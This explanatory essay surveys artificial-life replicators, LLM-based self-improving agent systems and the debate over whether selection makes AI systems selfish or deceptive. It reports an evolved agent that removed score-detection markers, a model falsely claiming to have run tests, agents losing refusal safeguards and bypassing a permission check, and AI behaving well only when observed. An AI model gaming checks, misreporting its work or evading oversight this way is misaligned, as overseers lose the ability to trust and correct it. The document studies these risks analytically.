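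Whether replicators appear depends heavily on the language. They arose quickly in a version of Forth in which a single byte could copy itself. They also arose in the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, where those using block-copy instructions eventually displaced earlier ones. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and a modified version of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. Both often took over when they planted them in the soup, so replicators could survive there but were too unlikely to arise.

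A random string has about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of matching a particular 25-byte program. Many other strings might also work, but the odds quickly become negligible as the required length grows. An AI agent that runs its own model needs gigabytes of weights, so it will not arise from random code. If AI replicators appear, they will descend from systems that people built.

### Language models and neural networks in artificial worlds

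Recent experiments replace some of the simple parts of these worlds with modern AI. In Core War, a game from 1984, programs called warriors share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and try to crash each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep adapting just to keep up with their competitors.

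As a baseline, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written warriors, 96% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But an average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 28% of them, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior that had to compete with all the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, the warriors gradually improved against human-written programs they had not previously faced. One of the best defeated 80% of those programs. Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike, though their code remained as varied as before.

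Competing against all earlier champions, rather than only the latest one, also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) by 77%. The parasites in Zaman's experiment had a similar effect when they could still infect old hosts. In both cases, pressure from past opponents made it harder to return to an old strategy.

The experiment's design partly explains why change slowed over the rounds. Each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition than the last, so the task changed less. *Digital Red Queen* is also breeding under the definitions used here, because the researchers' software selected and copied the warriors. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, but early trials with larger models brought no significant improvement.

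In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) made neural networks the replicators. Their world is a grid in which every living cell has its own network of 44 parameters, which calculates the cell's next state from the states of the surrounding cells. An empty cell can come to life only by receiving a copy of a living neighbour's network, with random changes to some of the weights. A network dies if its output falls below a threshold.

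The researchers ran 24 configurations for 1,000 generations, and populations survived in 20. The other four combined very short lives with frequent replacement of working networks, and their populations died out within a few dozen generations. In shorter runs, high mutation rates produced many different sets of weights but nearly uniform behaviour.

Here weights pass from parent to offspring with random changes, as instructions do in Tierra. But Jain and colleagues describe the result as drift among networks that stay alive, not as adaptation, and they do not claim that it meets any formal criterion of open-ended evolution. Results from a network of 44 parameters are also little evidence of whether random changes could improve one with billions.

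### What carries over to AI systems

Two of the results depend on few details of these worlds. Parasites can evolve wherever one replicator can use machinery that another maintains. Organisms can evolve to pass a test wherever the test decides which variants survive, their behaviour can differ between the test and their normal environment, and the survivors keep copying themselves. AI agents could meet both sets of conditions.

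Drawing on artificial life, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that designers have little influence over what a system produces when it rewards only survival and reproduction, and that tighter control may also make the system less inventive. They leave open how much control and inventiveness conflict. Experiments with digital organisms suggest that they do, since Ray and Zaman obtained their most interesting results by leaving the organisms free to exploit each other.

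The speed of evolution in these experiments is a poor guide to how fast AI systems would evolve. Lenski's Avida populations went through about 16,000 generations, which would take more than 40 years at one generation a day. But Avida's mutations were made without regard to their effects, and a better source of variation could make the process much faster. The language model in *Digital Red Queen* needed only 1,000 attempts per opponent to evolve its specialised warriors.

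These worlds were also much smaller than the internet and easier to survive in. Experimenters supplied the processor time, every organism ran on compatible hardware, and hosts were usually close by. Except in Ofria's test, organisms were removed by simple rules that did not change when the organisms adapted to them. People trying to shut down AI agents could change their methods, as Ofria did.

Adaptation may also have stalled because the environments were too simple. Avida's organisms ran out of harder functions to evolve, and Tierra's had little to adapt to except memory, processor time and other organisms. As with the protocells discussed earlier, the stall is weak evidence about populations in a richer environment.

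Most of the experiments also began with a working replicator in a language suited to evolution. Tierra's language tolerated random changes because it had only 32 instructions and let organisms find pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. Ray ran the organisms on a virtual computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate. But he thought this might never happen, because random changes so easily break ordinary machine code. That fragility offers less protection now that language models can make the changes.

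## Evolutionary systems built around language models

In many recent evolutionary systems, a language model writes the mutations. The candidates may be programs, prompts or whole agents, but the algorithm is usually much the same:

1. Keep an archive of candidates and their test results, starting with at least one that works.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. High scorers have a better chance, but weaker candidates may also get a turn.
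3. Give a language model the parent's code, often with a record of its failures, and have it write a changed version.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests.
5. Add it to the archive or discard it, then return to step 2.

These steps satisfy Lewontin's conditions, as other evolutionary algorithms do. A search program written by people copies the candidates, whereas the organisms in Tierra copy themselves.

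### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that evolves programs for problems in mathematics and computing. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). AlphaEvolve then draws programs and prompts from its database, has language models alter the code, and scores the results with the evaluator. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. To preserve variety, the system can keep several separate populations or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

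*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the language model's weights stay the same throughout. The evolving programs are solutions to a problem and don't help write the next mutation, so a better solution doesn't make the system better at finding others.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve search strategies instead of answers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model, which needs a lot of computing power, designs a strategy once, and ordinary computers can then run it many times using much less. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling-salesman problem. In 2026, others adapted it to encryption that lets computers process data without decrypting it. The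 work on Zarankiewicz numbers used OpenEvolve, an open-source program inspired by AlphaEvolve. These numbers concern how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold before it must contain a certain all-ones pattern.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the candidates are coding agents that modify their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

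The first agent was deliberately simple, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each iteration, the search program chose a parent agent, and a separate model read the parent's test logs and suggested an improvement. The parent then wrote the change into its own code, which produced a new agent. The models' weights never changed, so a child inherited only code, including the prompts and working procedures in that code.

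A child agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code. This resembles Soros and Stanley's minimal criterion, since an agent must be able to edit code to produce offspring here. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, 51.3% of the children qualified. The archive kept every agent that qualified, so a lineage could branch from an old agent as well as a recent one.

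#### The rule for choosing parents

The search program gave each agent a weight

*w* = *s* / (1 + *n*), where *s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))).

Here α is the share of test tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it already had. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent was its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose the archive holds three agents. A solves 20% of tasks and has two children, B solves 40% and has none, and C solves 50% and has four. Their weights are about 0.016, 0.27 and 0.10, so the chance of being chosen as the next parent is 4% for A, 70% for B and 26% for C. The rule therefore favours a fairly good agent with no children over the best agent, which already has four.

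#### Scores and comparisons

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. To save money, they tested each child on ten tasks first and gave only the promising ones more. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
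| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because one bad edit then held back everything that followed. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that always bred from the best scorer would have gone back to the parent at those points. In Avida, too, one path to the hardest function included a harmful mutation.

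The subset scores overstate the gain on Polyglot. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some shortfall is normal when researchers pick the best of many agents by their results on a few dozen tasks, because the top score probably reflects luck as well as ability. The improvement was repeatable, with three runs on Polyglot averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

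A human engineer might have made the same changes. The agents learned to replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to try several solutions and choose the best. The benefit varied when another model replaced the original. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the first agent, a difference of about three tasks in 225.

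#### An agent that gamed its score

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did not falsely claim to have used tools. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run the tests and they had all passed, although it had run nothing. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The maximum score was 2, and the agents couldn't see the code that calculated the score.

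Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating, and its lineage had tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Selecting for the highest score would have favored Agent 114, which achieved a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. But Agent 114 cheated by removing the markers used for detection, against its instructions, and did not solve the problem.

Such cheating happened more often when the agents could see the scoring code. Some later systems hide more of the test. AIDE², for example, keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). But hiding the test did not stop agent 114, because the measurement depended on markers that the agent could edit.

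### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later systems have changed the way parents are chosen, the evidence behind each edit, the procedure for making edits and the test itself.

#### Breeding for good descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by the success of their descendants. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The HGM therefore adds up the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, and scores the agent by the fraction that are successes.

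For example, suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its descendants solve 44 of 80. A is the better programmer, but the combined success rate of agent and descendants is 32% for A and 53% for B. The HGM therefore favours B, in effect selecting for evolvability.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the HGM scored 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, and that Group-Evolving Agents, which share experience within a group, scored 71.0% on SWE-bench. Researchers tested the two methods with different models and sets of tasks, so these scores don't show which is better.

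#### Learning from other lineages

In the DGM, a parent modifies itself after studying its own failures. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also lets the parent study the record of an agent from another lineage that attempted the same task. The parent then writes its own version of whatever the other agent did well, which transfers the method horizontally without copying code.

Liu and colleagues compared their system with the HGM, using the same model, the same first agent and the same number of tests and modifications. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the first agent scored 68.3%, the HGM reached 73.3% and the new system reached 78.3%, solving only three more tasks than the HGM. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the first agent scored 50.8%, the HGM reached 77.9% and the new system reached 93.2%. Without comparisons between lineages, the new system reached only 74.6%. Liu and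 colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

#### Changing the improvement procedure

The DGM's procedure for suggesting improvements was fixed, and its designers had written it for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put this procedure into the code that agents can edit. They tested the system on tasks other than coding, including predicting whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. The best agents typically predicted 71% of decisions correctly, compared with 59% for a version of the DGM that people had customised for the task. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that agents can do this customising themselves, but not that they do it better than people.

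The improvement procedure also worked on a new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to improve a program that grades solutions to mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the typical score rose from 0 to 63%, while the original improvement procedure typically made no progress. Transferring only the agents' improvement procedure gave almost the same gain, 62 points. But the starting score was zero because the program did not answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

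#### Changing the test

Tests can score a program, but some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark. Iacob and colleagues therefore evolved AI reviewers alongside AI writers. One reviewer grades all the papers for a fixed period while challengers compete to replace it. A challenger takes over only if it does better than the current reviewer on papers with known human decisions. The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

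A panel of AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers produced with fixed reviewers and 40.5% of those produced with evolving ones. This is weak evidence that the papers improved, because the panel also consisted of AI systems. The coding results are more convincing. On the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting passed 68.8% of tasks. It passed 75.0% with code evolved under fixed tests, and 82.1% when an evolving code reviewer supplemented the tests.

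Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In their system, ELITE, a language model proposes seven improvements and implements each in a separate copy of the same parent. It then reads the seven programs, decides which changes would work well together, and writes those into a single successor. Automatic checks establish only that the successor runs and has the required parts. If it fails them, the parent stays for another generation.

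ELITE's score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 60.0% to 85.6% in ten generations. The DGM reached 86.7% and the HGM 88.3%, but they had used those tasks to choose parents. On two other benchmarks, ELITE improved from 64.0% to 73.3% and 69.3%, while the DGM fell slightly, to 63.3% and 62.7%. Choosing parents by their scores on one test had apparently produced agents that were good mainly at that test.

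ELITE needed the automatic checks to improve. Without them, it ended at 59.4%, no better than where it started. Even a child that passes the checks can be nearly useless. In one generation, six of the seven children solved between 77% and 83% of the tasks, and the other solved 3%.

### Evolving prompts, and changing during a run

Prompts can evolve much as code does. Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues built in 2023, repeatedly picks two prompts at random, compares their scores on a sample of questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. The instructions for altering prompts evolve along with the prompts.

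Continual Harness, by contrast, uses a single agent that changes itself during one run, rather than a population. According to Rana and Singh, the agent can revise its prompt, skills, memory and subagents (helpers to which it delegates work). It can also combine these revisions with updates to the model's weights, without starting over. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while solving a software problem.

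An agent that changes continuously in this way risks carrying a bad lesson into everything it does next. The DGM can return to an earlier agent in its archive, which is impossible for an agent without saved versions. Restoring an old version would still not undo what the agent had already done in its environment.

### Does safety decline as agents modify themselves?

Selection preserves only traits that increase the number of successors. If the tests measure coding alone, a safeguard that doesn't affect the score can disappear by accident. Suppose each inherited edit has a 2% chance of disabling it. The safeguard would survive in 67% of lineages after 20 edits and in 20% after 80. If the safeguard also lowered the score, for instance by making the agent refuse a shortcut, selection would remove it faster.

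*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps no record, so it isn't passed on. The second saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again in later work. A model trained on that work could learn the same shortcut.

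Experiments have found such losses in agents that learn from their own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) called the problem "misevolution" and looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows. In one test, a coding agent refused nearly all requests for harmful code at first, but only about half after it began to use memories of its past work.

This is evidence that an agent can lose a safeguard without anyone attacking it, but not that the loss grows from one generation to the next. Gong and colleagues make a similar distinction about many of the studies they review. Some show that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and others that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but neither result shows that harm accumulates as a system repeatedly improves itself. To establish that, researchers would have to test the intermediate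 versions as well as the last one, and trace how a fault passed to descendants, since two descendants may develop the same fault independently.

The self-modifying coding agents provide little of this evidence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored the DGM's code changes and found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but coding scores alone determined which agents reproduced. Liu and colleagues say they did no dedicated safety audit of their evolved agents. They warn that a faulty edit can persist in an agent's descendants, which makes self-modifying agents riskier than a model that stays the same.

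Behaviour can change quickly, and a score may not show how much. In one *Hyperagents* run, an agent's notes recorded that generation 64 had judged 61% of papers correctly and accepted 53%. Two generations later, accuracy had fallen to 52%, while the acceptance rate had risen to 94%. This was a fault in a paper reviewer, not a safety failure, and the agent noticed it because its notes tracked the acceptance rate separately. A comparable change in how often an agent refused dangerous requests could go unnoticed if nobody measured it.

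### Are these systems still breeding?

The answer depends on who sets the selection criteria and who controls copying. The systems compare as follows:

| System | What decides which variants continue | Who controls copying | What the next version inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | An evaluator that a person supplies | People, through the search program | Code that solves one problem |
| Promptbreeder | Scores on questions that people chose | People, through the search program | Prompts and instructions for altering them |
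| DGM, HGM and Mendel Gödel Machine | Scores on coding tasks that people chose | People, through the search program | The agent's code |
| Hyperagents | Scores on tasks that people chose | People, through the search program | The agent's code, including its improvement procedure |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Human-chosen tests, and AI reviewers that must do well on data with known answers | People, through the search program | The code of agents and reviewers |
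| ELITE | A language model's judgement, and fixed checks that the program runs | People, through the search program | The parent's code with changes from several children |
| Continual Harness | No selection among copies | The system makes no copies during a run | The same agent keeps its revised files and any new weights |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the DGM as moving closer to an ecosystem and emphasise, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that it improves its own coding ability as well as its benchmark scores. Boudry's reply that people chose the benchmarks is correct for the DGM, but it no longer applies to every system, because no benchmark influences ELITE while it runs. A language model decides which changes the next ELITE agent inherits, but people wrote its instructions for this decision, the automatic checks and the rule that each generation has at most one successor. ELITE is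 therefore still a breeding program, though people have delegated most of the judging to the model.

Choosing a benchmark also gives people less control over the outcome than the reply suggests. The researchers wanted agents that did not fabricate tool use, but the highest scorer was an agent that had disabled the detector for it. Human selection therefore doesn't guarantee the traits people intended, though this doesn't make the process an ecosystem rather than a form of breeding, since dog breeders also get traits they did not want.

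Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have a stronger case about the direction of change. The DGM's designers fixed the improvement procedure, and *Hyperagents* made it editable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary experiments on automatically improving the rule for choosing parents, and suggest letting agents modify how the system evaluates them. They kept both fixed in their main experiments, partly for safety. If agents controlled both, humans would no longer set the selection criteria in any detail, though they could still stop the program.

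Evolving agents has also become faster and cheaper. The original DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. In tests by Ren and colleagues, one ELITE run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for a DGM run using the same model. Many more people can afford to evolve agents at that price, and not all of them will isolate the agents as carefully as the researchers did.

None of these systems has moved closer to an ecosystem by giving agents control over their own copying. The agents do not rent servers, move to new machines or keep themselves running, and the DGM, Hyperagents and Mendel Gödel Machine experiments confined them to sandboxes. ELITE removes one possible obstacle to agents evolving outside a laboratory. They would have no benchmark there to guide their changes, but ELITE's agents improved without one. However, those agents improved at coding, whereas selection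 outside human control would favour whatever helped copies survive and spread.

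## Does selection make AI systems selfish and deceptive?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies is enough to make AI systems evolve harmful traits, even if they have not escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich reply that the traits that selection produces depend on who does the selecting, and that people have so far selected AI systems for being helpful.

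### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition makes selection strong enough to weaken developers' safety measures.
3. Strong selection favours selfish systems.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build safe systems, he argues, but others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

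The first premise uses a loose notion of heredity. A model trained from scratch counts as a descendant if its developers reuse an older model's architecture or training data. A model that imitates a competitor's model also counts. Variation comes from the many companies and users who adapt AI systems to their own purposes.

The second premise is about how intense selection is, which rises with the speed of adaptation, the number of different systems and the amount of competition. Suppose two companies let AI agents run their advertising. After a year without mistakes, one company stops checking its agent's decisions and saves money, so the other comes under pressure to do the same. Companies may also loosen their agents' rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes earn more. Hendrycks sees a similar trend in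 AI's history. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but gave up much of that transparency when they adopted neural networks, which performed better.

#### What "selfish" means

In this argument, something can be selfish without intending to be. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that affect ants this way leave more offspring. Similarly, an AI system that takes over someone's job may be selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a human.

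Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases an individual's propagation, "often at the expense of others". If harm to others is optional, as "often" implies, an assistant that people copy because it helps them is also selfish, and the third premise becomes true by definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses a stricter definition, in which selfish traits expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Under this definition, a trait is selfish only if it both increases a variant's fitness and leaves people worse off.

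#### Why selection might not favour cooperation

Natural selection also produces cooperation, so the third premise needs a reason to expect little cooperation between AI systems and humans. Hendrycks considers several ways cooperation evolves and finds that most would not lead AI systems to cooperate with humans.

One is kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if

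*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is their relatedness. Helping a full sibling (*r* = 0.5) pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. An AI system's relatedness to humans is practically zero, while its relatedness to its own copies is close to one. Kin selection would therefore lead AI systems to help each other.

Cooperation can also evolve through reciprocity, in which each side helps because it expects help in return. Hendrycks thinks this would last only as long as humans had something to offer. Selection between groups would favour groups that include humans only if these did better than all-AI groups. Intelligent systems might also reason their way to morality, but this would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

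The point about reciprocity limits the argument more than Hendrycks acknowledges. Today's AI systems depend on people to supply electricity and hardware and to make nearly every copy, so being useful to people is still one of the best ways for them to spread. The third premise is more plausible for future systems that no longer need human help.

### What Lewontin's conditions leave open

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, in support of the first premise. The same equation shows why that premise does not lead directly to the conclusion. Let *z* measure how much of a trait a system has, let *w* be the number of successors it leaves, and let Δ*z* be the average difference in the trait between a system and its successors. The population's average changes by

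Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄,

where a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes between a system and its successors, including any retraining by developers.

Suppose half the copies of an agent are selfish and leave 1.1 successors each, while the others leave 1.0. Selection raises the selfish share from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If developers also find 5% of the selfish copies' successors and retrain them to remove the trait, the share falls to 49.8%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they are not enough to predict whether selfishness will spread. That also depends on which traits lead to more successors and how well developers correct the unwanted ones.

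### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich make this objection in terms of domestication. They say that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in its broad sense to show that AI systems undergo it, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They accept that the broad sense includes artificial selection, but deny that artificial and blind selection lead to the same traits.

The usual criterion for domestication is human control of reproduction. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* traces this criterion to the societies that introduced foreign plants and animals to new countries in the 19th century. Domestication comes in degrees. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. Domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own are called feral.

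Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have made most of them less aggressive than wolves. People often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least keep it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in a similar position, since people decide which models to develop and release, and companies quickly retrain a chatbot that encourages suicide or makes offensive remarks. In one respect, AI developers have an easier task than dog breeders, because AI systems have no wild ancestors to inherit instincts from. Boudry notes in a popular version of the argument that farm animals still struggle when people try to slaughter them, since thousands of years of breeding have not removed an instinct that evolved in the wild.

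Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that breeding would produce systems that work against their breeders.

#### Are the breeders free to choose?

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, arguing that developers' choices are better understood as natural selection acting through people, because developers who want to stay in business have to choose whatever keeps them competitive.

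Boudry and Friederich respond by citing two industries in which competition did not make products more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, largely because of public fear and strict regulation. Boudry also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that AI companies are now competing to build better-aligned models, meaning models that behave as people intend.

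These examples show that competition can favour safety when customers and regulators can see the danger. A plane crash is obvious, but a customer may stay satisfied with a chatbot that is slowly making them dependent on it. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its inner workings are harder to understand, so regulators cannot just prepare for a short list of known failures. The second premise is therefore most convincing for harms that are gradual, hidden or borne by someone other than the customer.

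#### Going feral

Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power could evolve dangerous selfishness. They disagree about what would happen if such systems were intelligent enough to plan their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich think the systems would choose their successors' traits deliberately, so selection would not be blind. Hendrycks predicts "fitness convergence", meaning that if AI systems can edit their own values, those that value only spreading will outcompete the rest.

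Hendrycks's prediction requires many independent systems in close competition. A single dominant system, or a group able to enforce an agreement, could keep values that competition would otherwise select against. With many competitors, planning within each lineage would not prevent selection between lineages.

An AI lineage that went feral would not immediately lose the traits its breeders had given it. One reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. The descendants of an escaped assistant might likewise stay polite and helpful for many generations, unless those traits made them less likely to be copied.

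### Many breeders and later stages of selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. They objected that many people select among open-weight models, and Boudry replied that dogs also had many breeders with different tastes.

Different tastes keep lineages apart only in the traits people disagree about. Suppose ten groups of users each prefer a different style of assistant, and 1% of the assistants in each group have a habit that makes people 10% more likely to install another copy. The ten styles stay distinct, but the habit spreads to half the copies in each group in about 48 generations. A trait can become universal this way even if no user ever chose it.

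Another objection is that selection continues after a company releases a model. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that "downstream platforms may select for engagement, virality, or evasion of filters". Other users may select for the ability to attack computer systems, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. Selfish traits could therefore return even if the original developer removed them.

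Boudry accepts that this may happen and cause harm, but attributes the harm to the people doing the selecting. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, for example, and we can explain that without calling cigarettes selfish. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect. Boudry considers this misleading, like saying that poodles' genes manipulate us into liking fluffy fur.

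Boudry's account is the simpler explanation when breeders get the trait they wanted. It works less well when the trait harms them or changes their later decisions. Users who choose an engaging chatbot may regret the hours they spend with it, and a company may find it hard to withdraw a product its customers depend on. The harm in these cases still begins with human choices, but that does not show that anyone wanted the result.

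### Does selecting for cognition erode control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's most distinctive objection is that AI developers select for different kinds of traits than farmers did. A figure from their paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, shows the contrast. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or the size of corn stalks, which did not help the animals or plants escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species, so they may be reducing their own advantage over AI systems.

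Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. Developers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control.

Chess programs are good evidence that an AI system can be skilled without being ambitious. But they are a poor test of whether skill makes a system harder to control, because a chess program can only choose moves. However well it plays, it cannot mislead its evaluators, copy its own files or persuade anyone to leave it running. A general agent with access to email and a computer might be able to do all three.

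The Price equation makes the disagreement more exact. Let *P* be a system's capability and *C* its controllability, each scaled to have a variance of 1. If the number of successors rises by *a* for each unit of capability and by *b* for each unit of controllability, selection changes average controllability in proportion to

*a* Cov(*P*, *C*) + *b*.

If capability and controllability have a covariance of −0.3, controllability falls unless its selection weight, *b*, is more than 0.3 times the weight on capability, *a*. If tests detect only half of the differences in controllability, developers must give the test results twice that weight. The covariance can also be positive, since a more capable model may understand instructions better and make fewer careless mistakes. In that case, selecting for capability alone would improve controllability.

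Müller, Steels and Szathmáry assume that the covariance is or will become negative. This is plausible for systems that can recognise and avoid supervision, but neither chess nor an analogy with cattle can settle the question. In their later reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that usefulness and controllability conflict. An agent that asks permission before every step is easier to supervise but does less work for its owner. This argument is stronger because it would apply even if the agent had no tendency to resist control.

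### What testing can miss

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 9.5% chance of revealing the problem. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

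Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders have always worked this way. They chose dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But Boudry and Friederich also mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. The history of breeding therefore shows that people can select for traits without understanding the mechanism, but not that they can rule out rare failures.

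A failure that testing misses will not necessarily spread, however. If it has no effect on the number of successors, it may become more or less common by chance. Selection increases it only if it comes with some advantage, and deception could provide one. Suppose a deceptive agent leaves a fraction *g* more successors than an honest one when it gets away with the deception, but testers catch and remove a fraction *d* of such agents. Deception spreads if

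(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) > 1, or *d* < *g*/(1 + *g*).

If deception gives agents a 10% advantage, it spreads only if testers catch fewer than about 9% of deceptive agents. If the advantage is 50%, testers must catch at least a third to stop it. Imperfect testing can therefore be enough, but the more an agent gains by deceiving people, the better the tests need to be.

Hendrycks worries that testing will also favour deception that is harder to detect. For example, Volkswagen's software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. An AI system that can tell when it is being observed could likewise behave well only at those times.

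Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, because a system that hides selfish aims must already have some. They also argue that a Darwinian account requires deceptive traits to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them. The first objection applies to deliberate scheming, but not to functional deception. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, had no aims to hide, yet they stopped copying themselves when tested. The second objection is harder to answer, because nobody has documented such a build-up in commercial AI systems.

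### Are deceptive language models continuing a story?

According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, language models already show "deceptive competence". Boudry attributes this largely to their ability to continue a narrative. The models learned from human writing, which contains plenty of lies and threats, so they produce these where they fit the situation. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will act like one, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

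Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) similarly argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models learn patterns of human interaction, including coercion, and reproduce them when power or information is extremely unequal. Costa (2026) also objects that safety researchers project intentions and feelings onto AI systems, and that this affects both how they design their tests and how they interpret the results.

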